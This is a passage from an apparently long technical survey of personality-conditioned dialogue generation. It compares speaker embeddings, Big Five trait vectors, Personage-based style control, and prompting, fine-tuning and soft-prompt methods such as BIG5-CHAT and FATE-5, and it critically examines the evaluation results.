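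To get an extreme extravert, Xing and Fernández set extraversion to 6.5 and the other four traits to 3.5. Extraversion becomes (6.5 − 4)/3 = 0.83, and each of the others becomes (3.5 − 4)/3 = −0.17. If $w_O$, $w_C$, $w_E$, $w_A$ and $w_N$ are the rows for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the vector is

$$v = 0.83\,w_E - 0.17\,(w_O + w_C + w_A + w_N)$$

As in the Speaker Model, the decoder gets this vector at every step.

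Raising extraversion from 3.5 to 6.5 always adds one $w_E$ to the vector, whatever the other scores are. But the decoder is nonlinear, so the same addition can affect the words of an agreeable character and a hostile one differently. A speaker with 4 on every trait gets a vector of zeros, which is the closest this network comes to having no personality. Xing and Fernández give their extreme extravert 3.5 on the other four traits, a value they call average. Because 3.5 is slightly below the middle of the scale, this character is also a little closed, careless, disagreeable and calm.

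A developer can enter any five numbers, but the sitcom scripts used for training had only 13 characters, and so only 13 different trait vectors. Nothing in training forces the extraversion row to represent only extraversion. If the characters with high extraversion scores happened to talk more about dating, that row would also make the model talk more about dating.

### Where the trait labels come from

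The researchers estimated these speakers' trait scores from text rather than from questionnaires. Herzig and colleagues used Personality Insights, an IBM service that estimates traits from social media text, and dropped agents with fewer than 30 exchanges because their text would have been too short to judge. Xing and Fernández ran a personality recogniser on 50 random samples of 500 utterances for each sitcom character and averaged the scores. Every line that Joey speaks in *Friends* therefore has the same five scores, whatever his mood.

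That recogniser comes from *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality* (Mairesse, Walker and colleagues, 2007). It estimates traits from features such as the share of words that express positive emotion. Its training data were recorded snippets of everyday conversation and 2,479 essays in which psychology students wrote down whatever came into their heads for 20 minutes. Sitcom dialogue differs from both because professional writers compose it to be funny, and Xing and Fernández acknowledge that the recogniser may not be ideal for it.

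A recogniser would make mistakes even on the right kind of text, because a single linguistic marker typically has a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.10 with a trait. Some markers also relate to traits differently in different groups of speakers. In one study that Mairesse and colleagues review, frequent use of "you" went with high conscientiousness in men and low conscientiousness in women. In another, American extraverts paused less than introverts, while German extraverts paused more. Recognisers trained on observers' ratings were more accurate than those trained on self-ratings, and for neuroticism the two kinds of rating can even be opposite.

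Averaging over thousands of lines, as Xing and Fernández did, removes much of the random error in a character's scores but none of the systematic error. For example, if the recogniser mistakes sarcasm for cheerfulness, averaging over more sarcastic lines won't correct the scores.

Wu and Sakai (2020), in *Response Generation based on the Big Five Personality Traits*, labelled single utterances instead, and their results show how labelling errors carry over to the chatbot. They trained a recogniser on Facebook posts by 156 people, then used it to give every line in 220,579 exchanges from film scripts a score from 1 to 5. Before training, they removed punctuation and common function words from the posts, which are among the clearest signs of style, so the recogniser had to rely mostly on content words.

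The trait estimates used as training labels bunched together. Openness was always above 4, agreeableness was between 3.5 and 4, and neuroticism tended towards either 2.6 or 3.9. "Let us go for a picnic!" scored 4.34 for openness and "Never mind." scored 4.33. A chatbot trained on those labels can't learn what low openness sounds like, because no utterance is labelled that way. Wu and Sakai found that their chatbot responded slightly to extraversion and neuroticism and not at all to the other three traits.

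Even extraversion and neuroticism were hard to separate. The recogniser tended to give lines with high extraversion a low neuroticism score, and Wu and Sakai changed both scores at once in their sample replies. With extraversion at 2 and neuroticism at 4, the chatbot answered "You are a good man" with "You're not gonna make it", and most of its replies contained the word "not". With the two scores swapped, it produced more interjections, such as "Oh my god". The label "neurotic" had come to mean something like "negative", which is roughly what the recogniser had measured.

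### Three levels of supervision

Training on text generated by Personage avoids the labelling problem, because the settings used for each sentence are recorded. In *Controlling Personality-Based Stylistic Variation with Neural Natural Language Generators*, Oraby, Reed and colleagues (2018) used Personage to generate 88,855 restaurant descriptions, 17,771 for each of five personalities: agreeable, disagreeable, conscientious, unconscientious and extravert. They studied how much information about style a neural network needs to reproduce it.

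Each description gives up to eight facts, such as name, price, area and customer rating. Oraby and colleagues switched off the Personage settings that choose facts, sentence patterns and synonyms. All five personalities therefore report the same facts and differ only in how the program joins them into sentences and which markers it inserts. For a pub called Fitzbillies, the agreeable version opens with "Let's see what we can find on Fitzbillies" and gives all the facts in one more sentence. The disagreeable version opens with "I mean, everybody knows that" and spreads the facts over five short sentences.

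Three networks with the same basic design learned from this collection. They differ in what they receive besides the list of facts:

- The unsupervised network receives nothing else and learns from all five personalities in one pool.
- The token network receives one extra item that names the personality.
- The context network receives a list of 36 style settings, each on or off. A small additional layer processes the list, and the decoder can consult the result at every word.

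The test used 278 new lists of facts, each written once for every personality. It was harder than training because about 72 per cent of the test lists contained seven or eight facts, compared with about 7 per cent of the training lists. Oraby and colleagues counted facts that a network left out, repeated or got wrong. They also counted style markers and ways of joining sentences, and correlated these counts with those in Personage's own text. The table shows their results averaged over the five personalities.

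| Measure | Unsupervised | Token | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts left out, per text | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Facts repeated, per text | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Facts wrong, per text | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with Personage, style markers | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with Personage, joining of sentences | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| BLEU | 27.7% | 34.6% | 37.7% |

The unsupervised network gets the facts right but loses the style, for the same reason that dialogue models produce consensus replies. For any list of facts, the training data contain apologetic, rude, chatty and other versions. "Damn" may be likely in a disagreeable text, but it is rarely the most probable next word across all five personalities, so it disappears from the output. The markers that remain are common ones in a fixed position. The network's marker counts correlate at 0.59 with those of the conscientious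 texts, which often begin with phrases such as "I see, well", and at about zero with those of the other four personalities.

The token specifies which personality to write, and that brings much of the style back. But the network still has to learn from examples which combination of settings "disagreeable" stands for. Personage also varies its settings at random within each personality, producing tens of versions of the same facts, and the token does not distinguish between them. Giving the network the 36 settings leaves it much less to infer. If the setting for exclamation marks is on, for example, the network only has to learn where to put one. For the extravert texts, the correlation for style markers rose from 0.57 with the token to 0.76 with the settings.

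The token network also makes about ten times as many factual errors as either of the others, 1.2 per text against 0.11. Oraby and colleagues suggest that the explicit settings help avoid such errors, though they don't show how. A likely reason is that, without them, a network has to keep track of which facts it has used while also working out the form of the text. The token network made the most errors in the disagreeable style, which uses a string of short sentences. It averaged 1.9 errors per text in that style, against 0.28 for the context network.

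The context network did better overall, but the token network matched the agreeable markers slightly better (0.35 against 0.28) and was only just ahead on the disagreeable way of joining sentences. The context network's texts were also less varied than Personage's. In a test, human readers recognised most of its personalities, but not all.

The correlations measure how well a network copies Personage, whose definition of an extravert comes from the hand-written rules. The context network also does not take trait scores as input, so a developer who wants extraverted output must first decide which of the 36 switches to turn on. The obvious source for that choice is Mairesse and Walker's rules.

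### Combining two personalities

Giving the token network two personality tokens at once might be an easy way to create new characters. Oraby and colleagues tried this with "disagreeable" and "conscientious", although every training text had carried only one token. The result looked like a compromise. The conscientious style described a pub called Browns Cambridge in two sentences, while the disagreeable style used five, two of which contained "damn". The combined style used five sentences and didn't swear.

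Oraby, Reed and colleagues (2018), in *Neural MultiVoice Models for Expressing Novel Personalities in Dialog*, then tested all eight pairs of personalities that are not direct opposites. They retrained the network on facts in no fixed order so that it would accept several tokens, and generated each text twice, once with each order of the two tokens, because the order affects the output. They had expected the output to fall between the two original styles and so resemble both. An even blend of two unrelated styles would correlate with each at about 0.7.

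| Combination | Markers: match with first | Markers: match with second | Joining: match with first | Joining: match with second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable + conscientious | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Conscientious + disagreeable | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Disagreeable + extravert | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.53 | −0.36 |
| Extravert + unconscientious | −0.11 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Agreeable and conscientious texts join sentences in similar ways and, as expected, so do texts that combine the two styles. The markers in the combined texts, however, are nearly the same as those of the conscientious style alone. Texts that combine the conscientious and disagreeable styles take their markers mainly from one style and their sentence structure mainly from the other.

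Combining the disagreeable and extravert tokens produces text whose style falls outside the range of the two original styles. Disagreeable and extravert texts are unrelated in how they join sentences, with a correlation of −0.04. Adding the extravert token to the disagreeable one should have raised this correlation, but it fell to −0.36. The markers in the combined text match neither original. Some of that mismatch is inaccuracy, since the earlier token network reached only 0.31 for disagreeable markers when it was imitating that trait alone. Inaccuracy does not explain why the sentence structure moved away from the extravert style.

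When two personalities were combined, the network left out more facts than it did with either personality alone in six of the eight pairs. With the disagreeable and extravert pair, it omitted 1.2 facts per text. Wrong facts became rarer in seven of the eight pairs, perhaps only because a network that leaves out more facts has fewer chances to get one wrong.

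## Speaker embeddings and trait scores tested on the same data

Two teams each trained models with speaker embeddings and models with trait scores on the same conversations. Herzig and colleagues studied customer service agents, and Xing and Fernández studied characters from television comedies. Their results show how much is lost by reducing a known speaker to a few scores, and how well those scores work for a new speaker.

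### Customer service agents, known and new

Herzig and colleagues drew their customer service exchanges from Twitter conversations with 62 brands. The average agent had 138 message-reply pairs, but the number varied widely.

In the first test, Herzig and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of each agent's pairs and tested on another 10 per cent. They compared a plain network, the Speaker Model of Li and colleagues, and their own network, which used trait scores estimated from each agent's training replies. In the second test, they left a tenth of the agents out of training. They could not test the Speaker Model on these agents because it had no vectors for them. They estimated the new agents' trait scores from half of the agents' replies and tested the trait network on the other half.

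| Test | Measure | Plain network | Speaker embeddings | Trait scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known agents | Perplexity | 11.49 | 9.25 | 9.62 |
| Known agents | BLEU | 6.3% | 15.55% | 12.46% |
| New agents | Perplexity | 21.04 | – | 19.64 |
| New agents | BLEU | 3.19% | – | 4.67% |

For known agents, speaker embeddings did better than trait scores on both BLEU and perplexity. Trait scores still achieved two-thirds of the embeddings' gain in BLEU and more than four-fifths of their gain in perplexity. Herzig and colleagues expected embeddings to do better because they are not restricted to personality, and can also encode the phrase an agent always signs off with or the product the agent supports.

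The trait network may also have done well because its scores can identify individual agents. The scores are finely graded numbers computed from each agent's own replies, so hardly any two agents share the same set. If one agent has an unusual combination of scores and always asks for a tracking number, the network can learn to connect the two, whether or not the scores reflect personality.

That shortcut is not available for new agents, so the second test is better evidence for trait scores. In that test, trait scores raised BLEU by 46 per cent, but only from 3.19 to 4.67 per cent, which is still less than the plain network scored on agents whose replies it had trained on. The plain network's perplexity was nearly twice as high for new agents as for known ones, even though it is never told who is speaking. Much of the advantage in the first test therefore probably came from having seen the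 agents' stock phrases before. The networks may have seen some of the new agents' phrases too, because with 633 agents and at most 62 brands, most new agents probably had colleagues in the training data. Their trait scores may also reflect the tone that their company requires of its staff.

Estimating the scores for a new agent also requires text that the agent has written. IBM recommended at least 600 to 1,200 words for the service that Herzig and colleagues used. The agents with the fewest pairs had only 30, which leaves 15 replies for the estimate, or fewer than 400 words at Twitter's limit of 140 characters.

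Perplexity and BLEU rank the three networks in the same order, which is reassuring because BLEU alone would be weak evidence. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* found no automatic measure that correlated significantly with human judgement on technical support chats about Ubuntu. Neither perplexity nor BLEU can test a designed personality, because no real person has written replies to compare with. To test designed personalities, Herzig and colleagues set the trait scores by hand and used human judges.

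### Telling sitcom characters apart

Xing and Fernández devised an automatic test that needs no reference replies. It measures how often a program, given only personality scores estimated from a chatbot's replies, can identify the character the chatbot is imitating.

Xing and Fernández trained the Speaker Model and their own trait network on about 86,000 exchanges from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. The 13 characters, six from the first series and seven from the second, each had at least 2,000 lines. Each network then replied to the same 2.5 million short lines from film subtitles, once as each character. Xing and Fernández deleted the 100 most common replies, which all the characters shared, and for each character drew 250 random samples of 500 replies from the rest.

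The personality recogniser by Mairesse and colleagues, which had also produced the trait scores for training, scored every sample from 1 to 7 on each of five traits. It counts how often a text uses words from 88 categories, such as anger, family and school. It also averages 14 properties of the words, including length, familiarity and the age at which children usually learn them. An early version, applied to recorded conversations in *Words Mark the Nerds* (Mairesse and Walker, 2006), scored conscientiousness using swear words, pronouns and the number of syllables per word.

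In the last step, Xing and Fernández used a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns boundaries between groups of points, to predict which character each sample came from. Each sample was a point whose five coordinates were its trait scores. They trained the classifier on four-fifths of the samples and tested it on the rest, rotating the fifths so that every sample was tested once. They repeated the sampling and classification ten times, without retraining the chatbots, and averaged the results.

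They report the results as F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision *P* is the share of the samples labelled "Joey" that really are Joey's. Recall *R* is the share of Joey's samples that the classifier labels "Joey". F1 is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the classifier assigns 200 samples to Joey and 100 of them are his. Precision is 0.5. Joey has 250 samples in all, so recall is 0.4, and F1 is 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. The overall score is the average of the characters' F1 scores.

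To measure chance performance, Xing and Fernández shuffled the names on the samples and ran the classifier again. They also ran it on samples of the characters' real lines, which should show the best result a chatbot could achieve.

| Source of the samples | *Friends* (6 characters) | *The Big Bang Theory* (7 characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled names | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Trait scores | 0.23 | 0.30 |
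| Speaker embeddings | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Real scripts | 0.61 | 0.69 |

All the differences within each series are statistically significant. Speaker embeddings made the characters easier to tell apart than trait scores did, but in *Friends* they got only about a third of the way from chance to the result for the real scripts. Xing's thesis repeats the test with k-means, which groups similar samples without using the characters' names, and finds the same ranking.

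Xing and Fernández argue that the gap between the two kinds of conditioning arises because trait scores represent a type of person, which should be more varied than an individual. The scores in the thesis suggest a simpler reason. The recogniser's averages for Leonard and Amy, two characters in *The Big Bang Theory*, differ by no more than 0.22 on any trait, so the trait network received almost the same input for both and could hardly make them sound different.

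Sheldon, the show's pedantic physicist, has by far the most unusual trait scores, at 5.73 for conscientiousness and 5.22 for openness. He is also the easiest to recognise, with an F1 of 0.87 from speaker embeddings and 0.86 from trait scores. Averaging the thesis's results for the other six characters gives 0.41 for speaker embeddings and 0.22 for trait scores, against about 0.14 for chance. In *Friends*, recognition from trait scores was no better than chance for Rachel, Joey and Phoebe.

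### Distinct characters that do not match the originals

These F1 scores measure whether the generated characters differ from one another. A chatbot could score perfectly by giving Joey, Monica and Ross distinct voices that sound nothing like the real characters. Measuring how closely the generated characters match the real ones requires training the classifier on the real scripts, then having it identify the characters in the generated replies. Xing's thesis includes this test, but the published paper leaves it out.

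The classifier was only slightly better than chance at recognising speakers, though Xing correctly points out that the difference was significant in every case. For *Friends* it scored 0.189 with speaker embeddings and 0.185 with trait scores, against 0.160 for chance. For *The Big Bang Theory* the figures were 0.187 and 0.213, against 0.139. Speaker embeddings also no longer lead, since the two methods are level on *Friends* and trait scores are significantly better on *The Big Bang Theory*.

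The two measures can diverge widely for single characters. In this table, "distinct" is F1 for the classifier trained on generated replies, and "match" is F1 for the classifier trained on the real scripts.

| Character | Speaker embeddings, distinct | Speaker embeddings, match | Trait scores, distinct | Trait scores, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheldon | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Penny | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
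| Amy | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Phoebe | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Ross | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Penny is the clearest case of the network producing a consistent character whose traits didn't match the original's. With speaker embeddings, her generated replies were even easier to pick out than her real lines, which scored 0.67. But the recogniser gave her real lines 3.91 for conscientiousness and 4.23 for openness, and the generated ones 2.24 and 2.82.

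Sheldon was the main exception. Both networks came within 0.25 of his real scores on every trait but extraversion, where speaker embeddings gave 4.68 and trait scores 3.90, compared with 3.11 in the scripts. Ross also seems to match, but part of his result may come from how F1 works. A classifier that labelled every *Friends* sample "Ross" would have a precision of one sixth and a recall of 1, giving him an F1 of 0.29. His 0.35 with speaker embeddings is not much higher, so his 0.47 with trait scores is better evidence of a match.

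Xing blames the weak match on the small number of scripts and on imprecise trait estimates. Another possible cause is that the classifier learned from one kind of text and was applied to another. The real lines come from scenes between friends, whereas the generated ones answer unrelated lines from films. If that difference shifts the classifier's scores, it could hide a resemblance that a fan of the series would notice. The trait network also made the characters more alike. Conscientiousness scores for the 12 characters other than Sheldon range from 2.50 to 4.88 in the scripts, but only from 2.93 to 3.85 in the network's replies.

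### How far to trust the recogniser

All these results depend on the personality recogniser, which is not very accurate. On the student essays that served as its main training data, its best models' scores correlated with the students' questionnaire results at 0.33 for openness and 0.24 for emotional stability. When Mairesse and colleagues had it sort the students into a high and a low half on each trait, its best general method was right between 55 and 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

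The recogniser's scores depend on a reply's subject matter as well as its style. Students who wrote a lot about school, work and home tended to have low openness scores, so the recogniser has learned to treat those subjects as evidence of low openness. Xing's thesis, however, excludes the content of replies from its definition of personality.

In *Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research*, Calefato and Lanubile (2021) tested both Mairesse's recogniser and the IBM service that Herzig and colleagues had used. Fifty software developers filled in a personality questionnaire, and the two programs scored their emails. Depending on the trait, correlations with the questionnaires ranged from −0.16 to 0.02 for IBM's scores and from −0.12 to 0.14 for Mairesse's. The two programs' scores also barely correlated with each other (−0.07 to 0.19). IBM had reported an average correlation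 of about 0.33 in its own tests.

The test was harsh, though. Fifty people are too few for precise correlations, and some of them were not writing in their first language. Calefato and Lanubile also deleted common words such as pronouns and articles before scoring the emails, which removed some of the evidence the recognisers use. But viewers would also find at least one of the sitcom scores strange. Monica, who cleans compulsively and organises everybody in *Friends*, has the lowest conscientiousness score of all 13 characters.

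An inaccurate recogniser is a particular problem for the trait network, because the same program supplies its training labels and rates its output. If the program wrongly counts long words as a sign of conscientiousness, the network learns to write long words when its conscientiousness score is high, and the program then rates the replies as conscientious. The test cannot reveal this error. The Speaker Model never receives the scores, so the error does not affect its training. Its replies were more distinguishable than the trait network's even though the measure favours trait scores, which makes that result more convincing. For the same reason, the trait network's small lead in matching the characters of *The Big Bang Theory* is weak evidence of a real advantage. Herzig and colleagues' comparison avoids this circularity because it scores the replies against what real agents wrote.

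Xing and Fernández did check whether the recogniser might only be detecting trivial habits of word use. They replaced its five scores with counts of the 200 most common words and ran the classifier on the real scripts again. F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.23 for *Friends* and from 0.69 to 0.19 for *The Big Bang Theory*. They conclude that the recogniser detects more than differences in word counts. This is right for the most common words, but the recogniser also uses rarer words, word length, sentence length and punctuation, and characters can differ in all of these without differing in personality.

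The scores for the real scripts are probably too high as well. Bernadette has only 2,198 lines, so the average line appears in about 57 of her 250 samples of 500 lines. Xing and Fernández therefore tested the classifier almost entirely on lines that were also in its training data. Among the characters of *The Big Bang Theory* other than Sheldon, the two with the fewest lines, Bernadette and Amy, have the highest F1 (0.78 and 0.72), and Leonard, who has the most, has the lowest (0.34). The generated replies are so numerous that their samples barely overlap. On new episodes, the real characters would probably be harder to tell apart, which would narrow the gap between their scores and the chatbots'.

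### What the samples leave out

The 100 deleted replies, of which Xing gives "I know" as an example, made up roughly seven in ten of all the replies. Removing them cut each character's total from about 2.5 million to about 700,000. The F1 scores cover only the remaining replies, whereas someone chatting with the bot would get the deleted ones too.

Xing also chose the filter by comparing nine settings, such as deleting the 200 most common replies or deleting each character's own most common replies, and keeping the one with the highest F1. This inflates the F1 the thesis later reports, but only slightly, since the nine settings scored between 0.242 and 0.271. Xing chose the filter using the Speaker Model's replies and then applied it to the trait network too, which slightly favours speaker embeddings.

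A sample of 500 replies also makes small differences look large. Suppose a character's extraversion score varied from one reply to the next with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of 500 replies would vary with a standard deviation of only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.045$$

If Joey's replies scored 0.1 points higher than Chandler's on average, one reply would not be enough to tell them apart. But their sample averages would be more than two standard deviations apart, so a classifier would usually distinguish them. The recogniser pools the text instead of averaging the scores of single replies, though the effect is much the same.

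The sample replies in the thesis show that a single reply may reveal little about the character. When asked "Do you love me?", the trait network's Sheldon, the most recognisable character in the experiment, answered "I love you too!" Its Joey said "Oh, of course I love you, baby," which sounds like him, and its Raj said "I don't love you."

### Personalities absent from the training data

On both datasets, speaker embeddings separate known individuals better, but only trait scores can be used to generate replies for new speakers. Herzig and colleagues' new agents were real people with their own trait scores. Xing and Fernández instead invented five characters, each with a score of 6.5 on one trait and 3.5 on the other four. They used the trait network to generate each character's replies to the same film lines as before.

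| Invented character | F1 |
|---|---|
| Extravert | 0.64 |
| Conscientious | 0.61 |
| Agreeable | 0.51 |
| Open | 0.46 |
| Neurotic | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.53 |
| Shuffled names | 0.19 |

The average is well above the trait network's 0.23 and 0.30 for the sitcom characters, partly because the invented characters' trait scores are much further apart. The most extraverted character in the scripts, Bernadette, scores 4.24, barely above the middle of the scale. No character in the training data scores as high as 6.5 on any trait, and the highest score is Sheldon's 5.73 for conscientiousness. The network was extrapolating far beyond its 13 examples, and larger inputs push its word choices further from the average.

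Xing's thesis has a harder version of the test, with 32 characters that cover every combination of very high (6.5) and very low (1.5) scores on the five traits. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.222, against 0.030 for chance. This is about as good as its result on all 13 sitcom characters (0.19), although it had more than twice as many characters to choose from.

Xing and Fernández conclude that the network has learned to generalise beyond its training data. It does respond consistently to scores it has never seen, but they did not test whether the replies matched the invented characters' traits, for example by checking whether the extravert's replies score higher for extraversion than the others'. The classifier learned its five groups from the generated replies, so the average F1 would still be 0.53 if the extravert's and the neurotic's replies had been swapped.

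## Personality and speaker conditioning in large language models

The Speaker Model and the trait networks that followed it had to learn how people talk from whatever dialogue was available. A large language model has already learned from enormous amounts of text by and about all kinds of people, so conditioning it mostly means steering it towards a manner it can already produce. Developers do this by describing the character in the prompt, fine-tuning the model's weights, placing learned vectors in front of the prompt, or changing the model's internal activations while it writes. Each method works with trait scores and can also be adapted to imitate a particular person.

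### Describing the character in the prompt

Persona-Chat, released in 2018, conditioned a model on text instead of a vector. Crowdworkers wrote short profiles of invented people, usually about five sentences each, then chatted in pairs, playing those people. A model trained on these chats takes the profile as input along with the conversation. A developer can therefore create a new character by writing a few sentences, which removes the cold start problem of speaker embeddings. But the profiles mostly state facts and do little to set the character's style.

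PersonalityChat (2024) added Big Five traits. It used a large language model to write new conversations from Persona-Chat profiles combined with trait labels, and smaller models fine-tuned on these conversations learned to respond to the labels. A year earlier, *Controlling Personality Style in Dialogue with Zero-Shot Prompt-Based Learning* (2023), which Walker co-wrote, had used no training. It returned to Personage's restaurants and to the five personalities that Oraby and colleagues had used. Its best method turned the list of facts into plain text, then had a language model rewrite that text in the requested style, following examples in the prompt. The method generated several drafts and ranked them. A classifier recognised the intended personality in every restaurant text, but the ranking could itself use an automatic personality detector, which makes a perfect style score easier to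 reach. Semantic accuracy, which measures how faithfully the text reports the facts, was only 78 per cent.

Current prompts often state the traits directly. A typical one, from the appendix of Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, gives each trait a score out of 100 and a short description. Conscientiousness at 20, for example, is described as "spontaneous, flexible, and less structured". Such a prompt takes almost no effort to write and works with any model that accepts instructions, including models whose weights the developer cannot modify.

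In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to trait prompts. Many of these prompts describe behaviour that means nothing for a text program, such as being the life of the party. Many also take their wording from the questionnaires that researchers later use to test the model, so a high score may only show that the model can match phrases in the prompt to the same phrases in the test.

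Prompts also give poor control over how strongly a model expresses a trait. Cho and colleagues tested Big5-Scaler, a prompt that sets trait levels with numbers, on three open models. They requested random trait profiles and then measured each model's traits with questionnaires. The measured scores missed the requested ones by 18 to 25 points on a 100-point scale. A model that always scored 50 would have missed by about 29.

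### Fine-tuning on examples of each trait

Fine-tuning needs dialogue labelled with personality, which is scarce. Li, Liu and colleagues built their own dataset from 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores and from SODA, a collection of everyday dialogues written by GPT-3.5.

They first trained five small "expert" models, one for each trait, on the Facebook posts. An expert receives the name of its trait, the level ("high" or "low") and the first five words of a post, and learns to finish the post. The top third of authors on the trait counted as high and the bottom third as low. A much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, then wrote replies to 10,000 situations from SODA while an expert adjusted its choice of words. If $z_{\text{base}}$ and $z_{\text{expert}}$ are the scores that the two models give each possible next word, the combined score is

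$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{expert}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

Because softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities, this is the same as

$$P(w) \propto P_{\text{base}}(w) \times P_{\text{expert}}(w)^{0.5}$$

If the expert assigns "awesome" four times the probability of "fine", the combination doubles the large model's odds of choosing "awesome" over "fine". The large model keeps the reply coherent and relevant, and the expert adds the writing habits of real Facebook users.

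Each situation has ten replies, one high and one low for each trait, for a total of 100,000. In one situation, a man called Sharif has helped a friend out of trouble and asks how she feels. In the highly conscientious reply, she suggests reviewing what happened and learning from it. In the introverted one, she wants to go back to her room and rest, and the disagreeable one begins "Save it, Sharif." Like Personage's restaurant recommendations, these replies differ in content at least as much as in style.

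Li, Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on these replies in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the reply with the requested trait more probable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies to prefer one to the other, here the high reply to the low one or the reverse. The fine-tuned models still receive a prompt that names the trait and the level. The table gives the average score (from 1 to 5) on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire when the researchers asked for a high or low level of a trait.

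| Method | 8B model, high | 8B model, low | 70B model, high | 70B model, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait named in the prompt | 4.7 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Ten example replies in the prompt | – | – | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Trait keywords in the prompt | 4.9 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Preference fine-tuning (DPO) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that training works better than prompting, but its advantage over naming the trait in the prompt is small and appears mainly at low levels of a trait. On the larger model, the keyword prompt did better than either kind of training. The researchers leave this prompt out of their main comparison because many of the keywords also occur in the questionnaire. That overlap is a sound reason to distrust the prompt's score, but it does not show that fine-tuning produces more convincing characters.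 Examples were the least effective kind of prompt, and the smaller model could no longer answer the questionnaire sensibly when its prompt contained ten of them.

Two graduate students evaluated the dataset, but not the fine-tuned models, by comparing 200 of its replies with replies that the 70-billion-parameter model wrote when the prompt merely named the trait. They judged the dataset's reply more expressive of the trait in 50 per cent of cases, less expressive in 10 per cent and equal in the rest. They judged it more realistic in 48 per cent and less realistic in 10 per cent. Their agreement with each other was moderate, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.50 and 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

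Personality conditioning can also damage a model's other abilities. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 59.8 per cent of mathematics problems without a personality, 29.1 per cent when the prompt specified high neuroticism and 22.1 per cent after DPO for the same trait. After supervised fine-tuning, it still solved 59.4 per cent. The method also handles only one trait at a time, so it can make a model anxious or disorganised but not a little of both.

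### Learned soft prompts

A soft prompt is a series of vectors that a language model reads in place of word embeddings. The vectors match no actual words, so training can give them any values that help. FATE-5, the system that Cho and colleagues published in October 2026, computes such vectors from five trait scores between 0 and 100:

$$S = E(b) = (s_1, \ldots, s_{64}), \qquad \text{input} = [S;\ \text{embeddings of the conversation}]$$

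Here $b$ is the list of five scores and $E$, the encoder, is a small neural network. Xing and Fernández also turned five scores into a vector, but they used a single matrix and fed the result to the decoder at every word. FATE-5 places its 64 vectors once, at the front, because a modern language model can use any earlier position at each word it generates.

Stage one trains only the encoder and leaves the language model unchanged. It uses about 30,000 replies from BIG5-CHAT, each with one trait set high or low, and 16,000 Reddit comments by people whose Big Five scores are known. The Reddit comments supply the intermediate scores that BIG5-CHAT lacks. The encoder learns to make these texts more probable given their trait scores, as in earlier trait networks.

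It also learns to make the model answer questionnaires consistently with the scores. For an item answered from 1 to 5 and a target score $b$ on the relevant trait, the correct answer is

$$\text{round}\left(1 + 4 \times \tfrac{b}{100}\right)$$

and for items that describe the opposite of the trait it is $\text{round}(5 - 4b/100)$. With extraversion at 80, the model should give 4 to a statement that describes an extravert and 2 to one that describes an introvert. This exercise turns out to carry most of the weight. When Cho and colleagues left it out, judges who compared two speakers picked the one with the higher trait score 51.3 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, against 75.3 per cent for the full system.

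**Stage two** repairs a side effect. Unfamiliar vectors in front of the conversation make the model's replies less fluent. Cho and colleagues therefore had the conditioned model write five replies for each of 200 random profiles, and a larger language model judged how natural each reply was and which trait scores it suggested. Each reply then received the reward

$$r = \text{naturalness} - \lambda \times \text{RMSE}$$

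where RMSE is the root mean square error, a typical size of the gap between the requested and the perceived scores, and λ is normally 1. A reply with a naturalness of 75 whose perceived profile is 20 points off gets 55. It beats a perfectly natural reply that is 50 points off. The best and worst reply for each profile formed a pair for DPO, which adjusted a small add-on to the language model's weights and left the encoder alone.

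The weight λ sets the balance between personality and fluency. Raising it to 2 lifted trait accuracy from 75.3 to 78.7 per cent but cut naturalness from 43.0 to 32.5. Naturalness fell to 19.4 when λ was 0, although that setting should have favoured it. The judge rated naturalness on only five levels, so most profiles had five tied replies, and only 37 of the 200 profiles yielded a usable pair.

Cho and colleagues compared FATE-5 with other methods by having pairs of simulated speakers with random profiles talk for ten turns about a topic suited to one trait, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Three AI judges and, on a smaller sample, 59 online workers said which speaker showed more of the trait and rated how natural the dialogue was. Two of the other methods are also trained: PsychAdapter computes vectors from the trait scores and adds them inside the model's middle layers, and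 DPG computes a small change to the model's weights. The results below are for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Trait accuracy, people | Naturalness, people | Trait accuracy, AI judges | Naturalness, AI judges | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric prompt | 73.3% | 74.4 | 63.7% | 39.4 | 20.7 |
| Activation vectors | 78.5% | 20.2 | 77.3% | 2.6 | 28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2% | 53.6 | 77.0% | 14.7 | 28.8 |
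| DPG | 69.9% | 66.2 | 66.7% | 33.8 | 28.5 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 | 75.3% | 43.0 | 10.5 |

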